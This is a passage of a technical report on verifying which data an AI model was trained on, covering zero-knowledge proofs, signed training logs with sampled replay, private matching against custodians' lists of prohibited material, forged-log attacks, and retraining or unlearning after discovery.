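A zero-knowledge proof of every training update would detect even a single undeclared item without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which swapping in a sample from outside the approved data makes the proof fail, except with negligible probability. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs generally don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

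The main obstacle is speed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of such systems, reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though low-rank fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. At three minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would keep one GPU busy for about three weeks. Proofs are slow because they have to account for every intermediate value and use exact arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for.

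Some newer proofs avoid this problem by certifying only a property of the finished model, such as how well it performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. They don't help here, because a model that had also trained on a stolen letter could have the same property.

Proving how a large model was trained from scratch is harder still. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that existing techniques would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They also note that existing proofs cover a fixed-point version of the computation, not the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform.

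They propose instead that the developer commit to intermediate results during training while an independent device records the traffic between the developer's machines. An auditor would later ask for proofs of randomly chosen parts of the training. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has measured the cost of the whole system, and a single altered step could again escape detection because the auditor checks only random parts.

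### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system they have run on models with up to two billion parameters. At each training step, a program adds a signed entry to a hash chain. The entry contains a hash of the data used in that step and fingerprints of the model's weights before and after the step.

The program makes a fingerprint, or sketch, by multiplying each matrix of weights by a smaller, fixed matrix of random directions. This is quick enough to do at every step, and anyone with the finished weights can repeat the calculation to check them against the record. Someone could alter the weights without changing the sketch, but only by altering many at once, which makes the change easier to catch by checking individual weights.

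The program also replays about 1% of the steps. A hash of each entry determines whether the program replays that step, so the developer has to commit to the entry before learning whether the step will be replayed. For a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

If a replay always exposes undeclared data, the chance of catching a developer who hid data in k steps is

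1 − 0.99^k

The chance of detecting secret data is 1% if it appears in one training step, 26% if it appears in 30 steps and 95% if it appears in about 300. The system is good at detecting a large secret dataset but would usually miss a rare item. Items with many copies are the most likely to be memorized and are easiest to catch when the copies are spread across many steps. However, a developer could put 30 copies of an item in one batch, which would reduce the chance of detection from 26% to 1%. Replaying every step would solve this but roughly double the computation.

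The guarantee also depends on the attestor, the component that signs the entries. It runs on the developer's own machines, and its code is scrambled to stop the developer from extracting its keys or imitating it. Liu and Sharma assume that this protection holds. They had an AI agent try to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours, but they acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. A company with months to try and a strong motive would be a much tougher test. A zero-knowledge proof or secure hardware could replace the scrambled code, but the proof would be slower and the hardware would require trust in the chip's manufacturer.

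The system's most useful feature for a custodian is the exclusion query, which checks whether a text was absent from the training data. The record includes a short hash of every run of, say, 32 consecutive tokens in that data. The custodian hashes each run of 32 tokens in its own text and looks for matches in the record. If there are none, and the developer made the record honestly, that exact text was not in the data.

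However, Liu and Sharma claim protection against a developer who falsely denies using an item only for cases where the verifier also has the training data. The hashes may also reveal the data. Under their definition, a simple formula relates each hash to the next, using only the token that leaves the window and the token that enters it. Someone who knew how the hashes were computed could probably work out both tokens, and eventually the whole text.

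### Comparing two secret lists

Even a developer with a trustworthy record can't simply send the custodian its hashes, and the custodian can't publish its list. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) found that all the commonly used perceptual hashes can be partly reversed to recover information about the original image. It concludes that the hashes are almost as sensitive as the images. A developer that keeps perceptual hashes of its training files for later searches should protect them accordingly.

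Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One standard method works like this:

1. Both parties turn each of their hashes into a number h using the same public rule.
2. The custodian raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the developer raises its own to a secret power b, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.
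3. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
4. Any item on both lists now appears as the same number, h^(ab), because the order of the powers doesn't matter.

Neither side can feasibly undo the other's secret power, so each learns almost nothing from the numbers that don't match. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes that widely used products already check passwords privately against lists of leaked ones, and that the same techniques could match exact hashes of known CSAM.

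The developer may also want assurance about the custodian's list, since a secret list could include lawful material that someone wants to track. The custodian can publish a commitment to the list and let an independent body inspect the entries behind it. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes a design for checking content on people's devices that combines private matching with lists outsiders can audit.

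Private matching doesn't stop a developer from leaving out an incriminating hash, so the developer also has to prove that its hashes came from the committed training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that could do this. The developer first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data. Auditors can then request any computation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct. For example, they could request a count of matches with a custodian's list, though the custodian would need to encrypt the list first.

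Exact matching misses altered copies, such as a resized photograph, however secure the cryptography is. In text, a search for runs of 32 tokens misses a copy if one token in every 32 has changed, so a 320-token letter with ten evenly spaced errors would produce no match, even if the model had learned nearly all of it. The search also can't look for anything shorter than 32 tokens, such as a patient's record number.

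Private matching of similar images is possible but slow. *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (2021) reports that an early scheme using PDQ hashes took 27.5 seconds to compare one image with a list of about a million. At that rate, checking five billion training images would take one workstation about 4,400 years. Ten thousand workstations could finish in just over five months, and newer schemes may be faster. For now, though, a developer might do better to let a custodian run an ordinary search on a secure computer.

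### What the record leaves out

Developers often start from an existing model, which may already have memorized prohibited material. Even a perfect record of the later training doesn't show what that model had memorized. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six, they found very strong statistical traces of the order in which the original model had seen its training data. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't erase the effects of earlier training, although these traces are far weaker than a copy the model can reproduce. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, which their verifier has to inspect separately.

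Training on text written by another model causes a similar problem. If that model had memorized a stolen letter, its text could include the letter or a paraphrase with the same private details. The developer's record would include this text, but an exact search for the letter would miss the paraphrase. To rule this out, the developer would need a record for every model that contributed weights or text.

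Training data is harder to verify for models trained before developers kept such records. A developer can commit to its old dataset today, but the commitment doesn't prove that it trained the model on that data and nothing else. If the developer saved checkpoints and the order of the data, a verifier can at least apply the overfitting test, as Choi and colleagues did with the public Pythia models, although the test misses small additions to the data.

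Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) also conclude, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, that neither a model's weights nor a replayable log of its training can prove that an item was absent. They showed that different data can lead to the same weights. A training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer could take an honest log and replace each batch that contained a prohibited item with a clean batch that had almost the same effect, leaving every checkpoint unchanged. A verifier who replayed the altered log and allowed for small rounding differences would accept it.

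*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) later found that existing attacks of this kind don't match the original gradients closely enough to escape detection. If every training step is reproducible to the last bit, as in OPEN-1B, the verifier doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences that a forger could exploit. The forger also has to know the weights at a given step to find a substitute batch, so a developer who publishes a commitment to the data and its order before training can't choose substitutes afterwards.

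The objection therefore applies mainly to records that a developer produces or edits after training. It also shows why a clean log is not enough if its origin is doubtful. If a model can recite a stolen letter, it contains a copy of that letter, even if a forged log shows that clean data could have produced the same weights.

### Removing an item found later

Custodians keep adding to their lists, so a search may find an item months after training. With a detailed record, the developer can find the first step that used the item, return to the last checkpoint before that step, and retrain from there without the file that contained it. The new model can't have memorized the item from the removed file. The developer needs to know only which file to remove, not what it contains.

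*ReplayAudit* explains that to resume training faithfully, the checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, among other things. This takes a lot of storage, since the weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes per checkpoint for a model with 405 billion parameters.

How much retraining this saves depends on where the item first appeared. If k copies were scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer would on average have to repeat k/(k + 1) of the training, which is half for one copy and 91% for ten. If a search finds 40 different items, the average is about 98%, and the developer might as well start again. Training on the least trusted sources last would reduce the retraining needed, but the Hubble experiments suggest that models memorize more of the data used near the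 end of training.

Unlearning adjusts the finished weights to remove an item's influence, which takes less computation than retraining. One method records how each batch changed the weights and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the item. Subtraction doesn't undo the item's effect on every later update, and storing the changes from every batch would be impractical for a large model. Many other methods need the item itself to work out the adjustment, and the developer may not keep a prohibited item for that purpose.

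Verifying that unlearning worked is also hard. A common definition of success is that the weights end up close to those of a model that never trained on the item. Thudi and colleagues point out that different data can lead to the same weights, so a developer could satisfy this definition without changing the model. They argue that an auditor can verify only that the developer carried out a particular procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) provides a zero-knowledge proof of this, with defences against forged batches. But if the procedure is only approximate, the model may still be able to reproduce the item. A custodian would have to test this by trying to extract the item, and a failed attempt would not prove that the model cannot reproduce it.

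When a prohibited item is discovered in the training data, the developer has to delete it, and after that nobody can audit the original training by replaying the steps that used it. Replays therefore have to take place during training, as they do in Training Witnesses. The developer can still keep the item's salted hash, so a custodian that has an identical copy and knows the salt can confirm which entry it was.
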